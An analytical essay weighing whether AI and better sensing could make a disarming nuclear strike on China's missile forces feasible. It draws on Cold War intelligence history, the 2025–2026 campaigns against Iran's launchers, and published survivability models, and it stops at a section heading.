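AI might eventually make satellites cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, because so much aerospace work is done at a desk. In Pimpale's figures for two American launch companies, producing goods and services accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and overheads account for the rest. Even if AI eliminated all the research and overheads, total costs would fall only by about half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require production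 costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Some of those costs are for engineers whose work AI might do, but others are for materials, welding and launch operations. Even if AI cut design time to a week, a satellite would still have to be built and launched before it could look for missiles.

The attacker also needs a weapon close enough to hit the launcher before it moves away. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h needs a little over four minutes to leave the area that one 100-kiloton warhead can destroy. Li thought that moving American submarines nearer than 4,000 kilometres would save only a minute or two. Pimpale suggests that a missile on a flatter path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. An armed drone overhead could strike much sooner, but it would have to survive in the defender's airspace. Long and Green thought America's stealthy RQ-170 surveillance drone might reach western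 and even central China if it avoided the strongest air defences. It had flown undetected over Iran and Pakistan, though one crashed in Iran in 2011.

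## What happened when hidden forces were hunted or exposed?

No country has ever attacked a rival's hidden nuclear missiles, so the closest evidence comes from peacetime spying on nuclear forces and wartime hunts for conventional missiles. Intelligence services have often found more than outside experts thought possible, while attackers have tended to overestimate how much they destroyed.

### The missile gap of 1961

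In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that his country was building many of these missiles, and American analysts had few ways to check. A 1959 estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961, according to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign, as speakers recalled at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

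American satellites called Corona began photographing the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960. According to the CIA (1975), photographs, agents and intercepted communications together settled the question of how many long-range missile launchers the Soviets had in late 1961. That September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers able to hit the United States (*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961). Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies had positively identified three launch complexes under construction, none hardened against blast.

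The Soviet Union had used secrecy to make a small force look large. The photographs showed how small it was and where some of it would be.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House. On 21 October Gilpatric said in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. In the WGBH interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said the speech was aimed partly at Moscow, which was disputing Western access to Berlin, and partly at America's NATO allies.

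The White House was also studying a first strike. Long and Green write in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that Kennedy ordered a plan because Corona had shown that the Soviet Union had no operational missile force. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, outlined one in September. It would have replaced the all-out attack in the existing plan with a low-altitude strike by a few dozen bombers on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites.

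Conditions for such a strike have seldom been better. The RAND analyst Andrew Marshall had concluded in 1960 that Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load and that none stood ready on the ground. But the estimate published by the Office of the Historian also gave a cautious president reasons to hold back. The agencies thought they had good coverage of somewhat more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. They had not previously suspected two of the five confirmed or possible complexes they listed. Most of the Soviet weapons that could reach America were on bombers and submarines. The Soviets also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so even a perfect strike on the intercontinental force would have left America's allies exposed.

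Kennedy did not attack, but his administration thought its nuclear advantage was useful. Long and Green cite the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin, who found that the administration believed it had this advantage until shortly before Kennedy's death in 1963 and based policy on that belief.

### Cuba and the Soviet build-up

Seven months after Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union was short of intercontinental missiles but had plenty of medium-range ones, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev later wrote that he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to even up the balance of power.

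Khrushchev already knew how few long-range missiles he had. He learned from the speech that Washington knew too and was willing to say so in public. Once the bluff failed, he had more reason to find a quick substitute for the missing missiles. Exposure therefore probably contributed to the decision, but it is hard to say how much, since the shortage and the threat to Cuba would have existed without it.

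Exposure explains less of the later Soviet build-up. American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had begun work on a smaller, second-generation intercontinental missile by about 1958. They also judged that construction at Yur'ya, one of the three complexes, began in the autumn of 1959, before the Corona satellites had returned any pictures. They expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred all along. But they also thought those leaders might not have settled their longer-term goals, so the events of 1961 and 1962 may have raised the final number. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

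The Soviet Union could no longer hope to hide its missile sites from satellites, so it also changed how it protected them. Long and Green describe a sharp rise in the survivability of the Soviet force during the 1960s, as the Soviet Union put missiles in hardened silos and cut their launch time from hours to minutes.

### Following Soviet submarines

The US Navy found many submarines by listening, even though they were supposed to be immune to this kind of exposure. At a certain depth, differences in temperature and pressure bend sound back and forth within a layer of water, where it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The Navy built a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to pick up sound from this layer.

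Early Soviet missile submarines had short-range missiles, so those based in the north had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. SOSUS gave the US Navy a rough position, and an attack submarine or patrol aircraft then took over the search. In March 1978, for example, Norwegian intelligence and American satellites indicated that a missile submarine would probably soon leave port. The SOSUS station in Norway listened for it, and USS Batfish intercepted it in the Norwegian Sea.

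An American submarine could sometimes follow a Soviet one for its entire patrol. American submarines collided with the submarines they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone, according to a history cited by Long and Green. In *The Third Battle*, a history of submarine hunting, Cote calls 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" for the American side.

A spy ring inside the US Navy gave the Soviet Union an unusually good way to learn how exposed its submarines were. From the 1970s, its new Delta-class submarines carried missiles that could reach America from waters near home, where the Soviet navy could protect them. Western analysts called these areas "bastions". The water there was too shallow for the deep sound layer, so SOSUS was much less useful. According to CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight*, CNA analysts worked out the bastion plan from hints in Soviet military writing,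 but the Pentagon, which expected Soviet submarines to scatter and attack shipping, resisted their conclusion.

The United States responded by building ships that towed long, sensitive sonar arrays and developing microphones that it could lay quickly around the bastions. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being able to identify Soviet submarines by hull number and feeling "very comfortable" that the Navy could do serious damage to the missile submarines at short notice.

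His recollection is good evidence of American confidence, but no war tested that confidence. Soviet submarines were also getting quieter, and Cote describes the 1980s as a decade of "acoustic parity". The submarines could still be detected, but the longer-range missiles and the bastions forced American crews to hunt them close to Soviet bases, where the crews faced more danger.

### The plan to hunt Soviet mobile missiles

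The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985. That July, President Reagan ordered the Pentagon to develop, "on an urgent basis", a way of attacking movable targets. A declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gives the goal as destroying at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile missile force. Meeting that goal against 100 missiles could still leave 25 to 50, so the plan was meant to limit the damage from a Soviet attack and fell far short of a disarming strike.

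The US government set up a Mobile Missile Task Force and paid for a stealthy drone that would watch launchers from inside Soviet airspace. The Cold War ended before the drone was ready, and the programme was too expensive to continue once the threat had gone. Signals intelligence may have achieved more. Long and Green quote a Russian officer who, citing Western press reports, wrote that the United States had located rail-mobile SS-24 missiles by intercepting their coded exchanges with command centres. Another of their sources reported that the Americans had found a way to block orders from the Soviet high command to its nuclear forces, a weakness the Soviet Union apparently later fixed.

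Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but predicted that critics would object to how often they wrote "likely" and "could have". That objection is partly fair for mobile missiles. The NSA history has two pages on the subject, but censors removed all of the text. A Russian officer's account is weak evidence because he was repeating the Western press. The evidence on submarines is much stronger because it includes named operations and commanders' testimony.

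Soviet leaders still had to plan for what the United States might be able to do. Long wrote in War on the Rocks in 2018 that by the early 1980s they increasingly feared it was learning to neutralise their deterrent. They kept investing in mobility despite the hunt. *A note on mobile missiles* (2021), a translated document from the papers of the Soviet official Vitalii Kataev, argues for keeping both rail-mobile and road-mobile missiles. The Soviet Union also developed a partly automated system for ordering retaliation.

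The United States had a similar fear about its own silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how Soviet missile programmes of the 1970s made Americans feel exposed and contributed to the American build-up that followed. As the title suggests, Podvig thinks Americans misjudged the danger.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. Coalition aircraft carried out about 1,460 strikes against the Scud force. Wu cites the campaign as a success for concealment because there was no evidence that the strikes destroyed any launchers.

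The result is weak evidence of how a hunt would go if intelligence agencies had prepared for it for years. Before the air war began on 17 January, American planners had not identified the surveyed launch sites and hiding places that the Iraqi crews would use, so aircraft had to search the desert for trucks whose movements nobody had studied. The coalition was also using conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead does.

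The stakes were also lower. Scuds were inaccurate, carried conventional warheads and could not reach the United States, so American commanders were unwilling to risk much to stop them. The US Air Force's own survey of the war said its Scud patrols could be called "less than aggressive". Pilots hunting nuclear missiles aimed at American cities would presumably have accepted greater danger.

Long and Green add two less convincing differences. First, Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers instead of radio, but a nuclear power that badly feared American eavesdropping might do the same. Second, they argue that a Scud is easier to hide because it weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which they treat as comparable to China's DF-31A and its launcher. Li's much lower estimate for a loaded DF-31 launcher would shrink that difference. North Korea's short-range launchers are closer still to Iraq's,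 so the Scud hunt may be a better guide to the threat to Seoul than to the threat to Los Angeles.

Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon had a more mixed result. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's longest-range rockets on the first day, though analysts often cite the war as another failed rocket hunt. Such strikes require finding the targets beforehand. The surviving rockets were smaller and had shorter ranges.

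### Iran in June 2025

Israel prepared for years before it attacked Iran in June 2025, infiltrating the Iranian military with agents and smuggling armed drones into the country. Partway through the twelve-day war, it claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles and that later waves contained only tens.

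The final losses may have been higher. Nuclear weapons specialists Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda wrote that Israel had eliminated about half of an estimated 400 mobile launchers, according to Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*. Both estimates rely on what the attacker could see and chose to report, rather than on ground inspections.

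Iran had expected its large underground bases, known as "missile cities", to protect its missile force. But launchers had to come out to fire, and Iran's air defences could not keep Israeli aircraft away from the exits. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes Israeli pilots hitting launchers and support vehicles as they emerged, and bombing tunnel entrances to trap the missiles still inside.

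Iran nevertheless fired about 500 missiles during the war. Israel said that 31 hit populated areas. The shrinking salvos show that the strikes disrupted Iran's force, but not how many launchers they destroyed. Israel killed around three dozen commanders, and some crews may have been cut off from command or trapped underground. Others may have been saving missiles for a longer war.

Iran's leaders rebuilt the missile force after the ceasefire. They also put into practice a "mosaic defence", in which local commanders can keep fighting when their superiors are dead or out of contact. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that Iran had developed this system over two decades but did not fully implement it until the next war.

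### Iran in 2026

That war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked together. The Israeli Air Force soon said that it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers, according to CEPA, an American think tank, and both militaries released videos of launchers exploding. But The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that by mid-March, another week of intensive bombing had barely changed the Israeli count.

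American intelligence agencies privately estimated that far more of Iran's missile force had survived than officials acknowledged. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues described an assessment from around the start of April in CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, described others from early May. President Trump was still giving a much lower figure in June, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported an American estimate from November.

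| 2026 | Official claims | US intelligence, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Israel: about two-thirds of launchers destroyed | – |
| Early April | Israel: 20–25% of launchers operational | About half of launchers intact, possibly including buried ones |
| April–May | US defence secretary: Iran "combat-ineffective for years to come" | About 70% of launchers and 70% of missiles remaining |
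| June | Trump: 22% of missile arsenal left | – |
| November | – | 1,500–2,500 missiles, more than half the pre-war stock |

None of these figures is fully independent, since even the leaked assessments came from one of the attackers. Those assessments are still more credible than the public claims, because the agencies had no obvious reason to understate their own side's success.

Much of the disagreement in April was about which launchers to count. Israel left out launchers that were intact but stuck behind collapsed entrances, while the American figure may have included them. *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*, a Times of Israel article, reported that Israel had put the pre-war force at about 470 launchers. On that basis, Israel thought about 95 to 120 were usable and the Americans thought about 235 still existed. The difference is 115 to 140 launchers,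 many of which may have been buried but recoverable.

The rise to 70 per cent a month later is harder to explain. It would mean about 330 launchers, nearly 100 more than before. If the April figure already included the buried launchers, clearing tunnels could not have produced that increase. Either Iran had repaired or added launchers very quickly, or American analysts had substantially undercounted them. After five weeks of bombing with air superiority over Iran, the attackers still did not know how many launchers were left.

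According to Small Wars Journal (2026), part of the problem was that Iran had invested in deep, redundant tunnels for five decades, which made it nearly impossible to assess the damage fully. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

Officials preferred to cite the fall in Iranian fire. On 19 March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said ballistic missile attacks on American forces were down 90 per cent. Like the smaller salvos of 2025, this was a real military gain but a poor measure of how much of the force had survived. Britzky and colleagues reported that Iranian crews were hiding underground and had some success in firing and then driving away before aircraft could find them.

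American commanders tried to seal many of the entrances to Iran's underground bases instead of trying to destroy more of the bases. They did so because they had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with North Korea or China, officials told the New York Times. American and Israeli aircraft also bombed bulldozers and other equipment that Iran was using to reopen the entrances.

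This delayed Iran, but not for long. By early May, Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities, which American agencies judged at least partly operational. They included 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Satellite photographs broadly support this. Strikes in June 2025 and March 2026 hit a base at Dezful and buried its entrance, but within months Iranian crews were digging it out again, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026). At Kangavar, Iran repaved the road to a blocked missile base within weeks.

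The November estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles may also include some built after the bombing, because American intelligence thought Iran could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month.

### What an attacker can tolerate

Israel went to war in 2025 expecting some Iranian missiles to get through, and the hundreds that Iran launched did not make the war a failure. A nuclear warhead on just one of the missiles that hit populated areas might have destroyed much of a city. The campaigns against Iran therefore show only that Israel and the United States accepted a risk of conventional retaliation, not how small a risk of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack on a nuclear power.

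Even Israel's most favourable figure would be far too low for a disarming strike. In April, Israel claimed to have put 80 per cent of launchers out of action. An attacker with that success rate would have an 11 per cent chance of stopping all of ten North Korean intercontinental missiles, if each launcher's fate were independent of the others'. With the American figure of half, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Both estimates overstate the attacker's chances, because the campaign against Iran took five weeks and some of the launchers were only trapped, so a nuclear power could dig out a missile a month later and still retaliate.

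A nuclear attack would also differ in ways that help the attacker. The attacker could use warheads powerful enough to crush tunnels or destroy launchers over a wide area, and would have little reason to save its best weapons for another war. But it would have to hit nearly everything at once. Iran's launchers revealed their positions each time they fired, so the attackers could find some of them after a salvo, whereas a nuclear force might need to fire only once.

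Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force in June 2025. After 18 months of preparation, its security service hid small drones in cargo trucks, drove them into Russia and launched them at air bases. CSIS reports that the drones hit about 40 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that an attacker could safely attack a whole arsenal. The bombers were parked in the open, and their loss left Russia's nuclear missiles and submarines intact.

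## Could better sensing make a disarming strike on China reliable?

Better sensing could greatly reduce the number of Chinese missiles that survive an American attack. One set of calculations suggests that a surprise attack would already leave very few missiles. But once China has dispersed its mobile launchers, even an excellent search would probably miss some, and the United States cannot check its success rate before it attacks.

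### Inside Wu's model

Wu built the 2020 exchange model to estimate how many Chinese missiles could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. The estimate depends on five things:

1. Alert level: whether the force is at ordinary readiness or has had time to disperse.
2. Basing: whether a missile is in a silo, in a garrison or at an underground site away from the garrison.
3. Detection: the chance that the attacker knows where the missile is.
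4. Destruction: the chance that the attack destroys a missile the attacker has located.
5. Reliability: the chance that a surviving missile and its warhead work.

For *n* missiles based in the same way, the average number able to retaliate is *n* × (1 − *dk*) × *r*. Here *d* is the chance that the attacker detects a given missile, *k* is the chance that it destroys a missile it has detected, and *r* is the missiles' reliability.

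Suppose China has 20 mobile missiles in garrison, and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of locating each one. If *k* is 90 per cent and *r* is 80 per cent, about two missiles could retaliate. If the launchers disperse and the chance of detection falls to 60 per cent, about seven could. These numbers are illustrative and not Wu's, but they show why the alert level matters so much. Dispersal more than triples the number of missiles that could retaliate, without either side gaining or losing a weapon.

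Wu's model rated China's retaliation in 1984 as far from assured. Chinese officials began to speak of an ability to retaliate at about that time, so they were evidently satisfied with much less than assured retaliation. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, the abstract of a talk at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Wu (2019) argues that this is partly because Chinese thinking emphasises the taboo against using nuclear weapons, so China's leaders expect restraint from an attacker even if their own force is weak.

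Wu also thought it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical ability. This is a modest forecast, since Wu rated the 2010 level as low. It also depends on China's actions, because Wu said in another abstract for the talk that China would probably have to keep improving its forces and, if necessary, add to them.

The chance of detection is the least certain input. Engineers can estimate a warhead's accuracy from test flights, but outsiders have to guess how well American intelligence can find a Chinese launcher. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the result depends on the chance of detection than for predicting the outcome of a real attack.

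### The model rerun for 2025 and 2035

CSIS reran Wu's calculation for China's forces in 2025 and for a possible force in 2035. It found that probably none of today's silos would survive a strike by accurate warheads from American submarines. Even if China fills its new silo fields over the next decade, only two or three missiles would survive on average.

That is close to what Lieber and Press's figure for silos would give. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 350 silos, and each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, 3.5 silos survive on average. In CSIS's simulation, only half of the missiles have their warheads attached in peacetime. If all of them did, the number of usable survivors might double but would still be tiny.

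CSIS's result for silos assumes that China does not fire the missiles before the attack lands. CSIS thought China's warning system, with three early-warning satellites in orbit, was too thin to allow such a launch. Kristensen and colleagues cite a Pentagon estimate that China had five by early 2025. If China could detect an attack and launch in time, hundreds of missiles might escape the silos instead of two or three, however accurate the American warheads were.

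In CSIS's calculation, mobile missiles survive poorly if the attack catches them in garrison. They survive much better on high alert, but CSIS estimated that an American strike in the 2030s could still leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving. It also assumes that every Chinese brigade now deployed or in development has its full set of launchers, so the low number does not come from assuming a small force.

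China's submarines add little to the total. CSIS says China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines at sea at all times. But it says American and allied forces would probably confine the submarines to protected waters near China in a crisis. From there, even their newest missile could not reach most of the United States. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, Wu (2011) judged the Type 094 noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water.

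CSIS nevertheless thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit these weaknesses, partly because the country also has to deter Russia. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold back half of its deployed warheads for that purpose, and concludes that a strike on China would use up too many of the rest.

Striking China's silos could leave the United States with few warheads for mobile launchers. The last arms treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. If the United States used half of them, or 775, firing two at each of 350 silos would take 700 and leave 75 for everything else. By the earlier estimate, it would need about nine warheads to cover the roads around a launcher that had been out of sight for 15 minutes, so the remaining 75 would cover about eight such launchers. The United States could put stored warheads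 back on its missiles, but that would take time and China might notice.

Secrecy about which silos hold missiles helps China because the United States would have to use two warheads on each empty silo that looks full. If the United States knew that only 100 silos held missiles, and which ones, it could attack them with 200 warheads instead of 700.

Conventional weapons could make up only part of the shortage. CSIS notes that a war with China might already have depleted American stocks of cruise missiles, and both CSIS and Kristensen and colleagues say the new silo fields are beyond those missiles' range. Armed aircraft could wait over an area until a launcher appeared, as they did over Iran, but the United States would need a degree of control over Chinese airspace that CSIS thinks it might not achieve.

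### Would some missiles always survive?

Kristensen and colleagues say that launchers in China's mountain tunnels would make some retaliation impossible to prevent. CSIS's high-alert result is consistent with this, since 22 launchers would be enough to destroy many cities. The two accounts differ on a surprise attack. Kristensen and colleagues expect a period of tension in which China would attach its warheads and disperse, while CSIS also calculates what happens if China has not dispersed.

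They also treat tunnels differently. Kristensen and colleagues consider tunnels spread over a vast mountainous area too numerous and scattered for an attacker to deal with. In the model, an underground site is another place where American sensors may detect a launcher. CSIS adds that the United States has shown it can use conventional weapons to block access to deeply buried sites, so the attacker may not need to destroy the launcher inside.

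The 2026 war against Iran offers some support for both views. American and Israeli aircraft sealed many tunnels, but Iran reopened most of them within weeks. Whether a trapped launcher counts as having survived depends on how long the defender's government and crews can hold out. An attacker that expects to win within hours might ignore a trapped launcher, but it would have to keep bombing the tunnel entrances for as long as the war lasted.

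Kristensen and colleagues are probably right about a force that has had warning. Their argument is weaker for a surprise attack, because tunnels elsewhere don't protect launchers that are still in their garages.

People who have played China in war games have been more confident than CSIS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes exercises on a war over Taiwan in which the teams playing China considered either 700 or 1,000 warheads enough for a secure second strike. Their judgements are evidence of how a larger arsenal might affect Chinese confidence, but the players could not test whether the warheads would survive.

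### What better detection would change

The table applies the model's logic to a hypothetical force of 150 mobile launchers on high alert. It assumes that one weapon has a 95 per cent chance of destroying a launcher the attacker has located, and that two weapons fired at the same launcher succeed or fail independently.

| Chance of locating each launcher | Average survivors, one weapon per launcher | Average survivors, two weapons per launcher |
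|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79 | 75 |
| 80% | 36 | 30 |
| 90% | 22 | 15 |
| 95% | 15 | 8 |
| 99% | 9 | 2 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 0.4 |

With one weapon per launcher, each percentage point added to the chance of detection leaves about 1.4 fewer launchers to retaliate, so going from 80 to 90 per cent helps the attacker as much as going from 90 to 100. Even perfect detection leaves seven or eight launchers on average, because some weapons miss. At that point, better sensors help only if they guide the weapons more accurately or quickly show which launchers need a second shot.

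Even when few launchers survive on average, the chance of destroying all of them can be low. With 99 per cent detection and two weapons per launcher, an average of two launchers survive, but the chance of destroying all 150 is only about 15 per cent. Perfect detection raises that chance to 69 per cent. These figures assume that failures are independent, and a single undiscovered tunnel complex would make them too optimistic for the attacker.

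China could offset part of the improvement by building more launchers. If the chance of detection rose from 90 to 95 per cent, China would need about 73 more launchers to keep 22 survivors against an attacker firing one weapon at each. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) makes the general point that states can offset better tracking by building up their nuclear forces. The attacker would then need more weapons as well as better sensors.

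### Pimpale's six requirements

Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could overcome all these obstacles by the mid-2030s. Pimpale lists six requirements for a disarming strike. The attacker must prevent the defender from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down whatever survives. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

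Pimpale thinks these requirements have protected nuclear powers because they are too expensive to meet, not because they are physically impossible. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the leading country could afford several huge military projects at once, while other countries would still pay as much as before for their countermeasures.

AI would therefore contribute mainly by designing cheaper satellites, drones and interceptors. This differs from the claim that software will find launchers in existing images, and it would take longer to happen. China would also have years of notice. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals would see large new sensor networks and missile defences being built and have time to respond.

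Pimpale expects radar satellites to find submarines by the wakes they leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers to detect them down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow them. Winter-Levy argued in the interview, seven months before Pimpale's article, that the ocean is vast and noisy, that most underwater drones lack endurance, and that a defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. This disagreement matters more for American, British or Russian submarines than for Chinese ones, which the United States may be able to contain without any breakthrough.

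In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects the same radar satellites to find mobile launchers, but moves too quickly from imaging launchers to tracking them. Radar satellites cannot see into tunnels, and a well-camouflaged parked launcher may look like something else. Pimpale's better argument is that China and Russia keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker would need to track them only if the defender had been alerted. CSIS's peacetime figures support this. Surprise could therefore help the attacker more than any plausible improvement in sensors, but an attacker that spent a decade building the other parts of Pimpale's plan would find surprise hard to achieve.

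Pimpale's solution to the taboo would also make mobile launchers harder to destroy. Because silos don't move, more accurate missiles could destroy them with much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But the radius within which blast destroys a vehicle grows roughly with the cube root of a warhead's power, so if a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.9 kilometres, a one-kiloton warhead does so within about 600 metres. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could leave the smaller area in less than a minute, instead of a little over four. The attacker would have to know the launcher's position almost exactly, or use larger warheads and accept many more deaths.

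The United States does not have the kind of AI lead that Pimpale has in mind, at least among models that outsiders can measure. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider.

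None of these figures measures a gap in sensing. A three-month lead in language models does not provide satellites over Gansu or years of recordings of Chinese missile brigades. The United States could have a large advantage in finding launchers even if its lead in AI models were small, because it has spent decades building its intelligence services. China could also catch up in AI and still not know how much those services had found.

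### AI as a tool for hiding

Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, expects AI to help deception as well as detection. According to Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI may become a "fog of war machine" and so help nuclear deterrence survive.

Deceiving several sensors at once is hard to organise. A dummy launcher that looks real on radar will not fool an analyst for long if it has no support trucks, sends no radio messages and never visits a maintenance building. Software could coordinate the dummies' movements, support vehicles and radio traffic so that every American sensor received consistent false evidence. It could also vary the plan each day so that the dummies did not follow a recognisable pattern.

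A defender could even mislead an attacker's software deliberately. If missile crews left their garrison by the eastern road in every exercise for five years, a program trained on data from those years would direct the search to the valleys to the east. If the crews then went west in a crisis, the attacker would confidently search the wrong place. A change like this causes larger errors in programs that rely more heavily on past behaviour.

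Deception is difficult because the defender doesn't know exactly which sensors the attacker has or how its software identifies targets. China can test its dummies against its own satellites, but those tests can't confirm that the dummies would fool the United States. Each false convoy also takes trucks and soldiers away from the real force.

Uncertainty about whether the deception has worked still hurts the attacker more. Even if both sides think that nine out of ten tricks have failed, China may still have some hidden launchers, so the United States cannot count on a disarming strike. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also argues that parts of the search may be impossible to compute even for very advanced AI. Winter-Levy was unsure about this claim, but the argument for deception does not depend on it.

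Bracken is much more worried than Geist about tracking. In September 2026 he wrote that AI, combined with sensors in space, drones and hacked phones, was making it possible to track and destroy targets that had once relied on movement, though he added that no technical advantage lasts long because rivals copy it or find something better. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also thought a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of mobile launchers and submarines, weakening deterrence and setting off an arms race.

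If Bracken is right on both points, the danger is a temporary American advantage. China's force might be hard to find for years, become much easier to find after an American breakthrough, then hard to find again once China adapted. Winter-Levy called such periods of exposure windows of vulnerability. They could be especially dangerous if the breakthrough came from better analysis of data that the United States already collects, since China might have no warning.

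### A strike nobody can rehearse

An attacker could exploit such a window only if it knew the window was open. Lalwani doubted that a president would accept without question a claim that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She also pointed out that no one can test a disarming strike in advance.

American forces can test many parts of the system. They can hide their own trucks and see whether the software finds them, fire missiles at empty desert, and practise sending new targets to submarines. They can also predict where a Chinese launcher will go during an exercise and see whether it turns up there. Such tests would improve the system and might justify a good deal of confidence in it.

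A test on real Chinese launchers can only use the launchers that American intelligence eventually detects. If analysts found 90 launchers in a month from satellite images and 90 from intercepted radio messages, with 81 on both lists, they would have found 99 in total. Statisticians estimate the full number by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. That gives 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100, so the analysts would conclude that they had missed only one.

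That calculation works if the two methods miss launchers for unrelated reasons. If ten more launchers sit silently in an undiscovered tunnel, neither method can detect them, so both lists and the estimate of 100 stay the same. A spy might reveal the tunnel, but hearing nothing from spies is poor evidence that no such tunnel exists.

Doubts about the whole system soon matter more than its reported accuracy. If the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has deceived the system and kept some launchers hidden, the president cannot put the chance of complete success above 90 per cent, however accurate the engineers say the system is. Raising that limit would require showing that China had not deceived the system.

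AI could make that harder to show. Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build generative AI models have trouble tracing how a model reached a particular answer. An analyst who concludes that a launcher is in a certain barn can explain why and answer questions. A program that combines thousands of faint signals may be right more often than the analyst but give a president less reasoning to examine.

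The strike would also have to work everywhere at once. American forces would have to attack silos, garrisons, dispersed launchers and submarines within minutes of each other, while cyber operators tried to delay China's orders. The operators could not safely test their malware on the real Chinese network, so they would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as their knowledge of the original.

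Winter-Levy expected these limits to slow the use of even a sudden advance in AI. Armed forces need time to test a new system, change their plans and train their people. He also noted that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate an attack.

These arguments make a cold-blooded disarming strike unlikely, but they assume that leaders will take the lack of testing seriously. Governments have gone to war on bad intelligence. Advisers who wanted a strike could present a program's estimate as if it were a measured success rate, and a president who already feared an imminent Chinese launch might not ask where the number came from. That president would also weigh the strike against the danger of waiting, and might accept a much lower chance of success.

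### Shooting down the survivors

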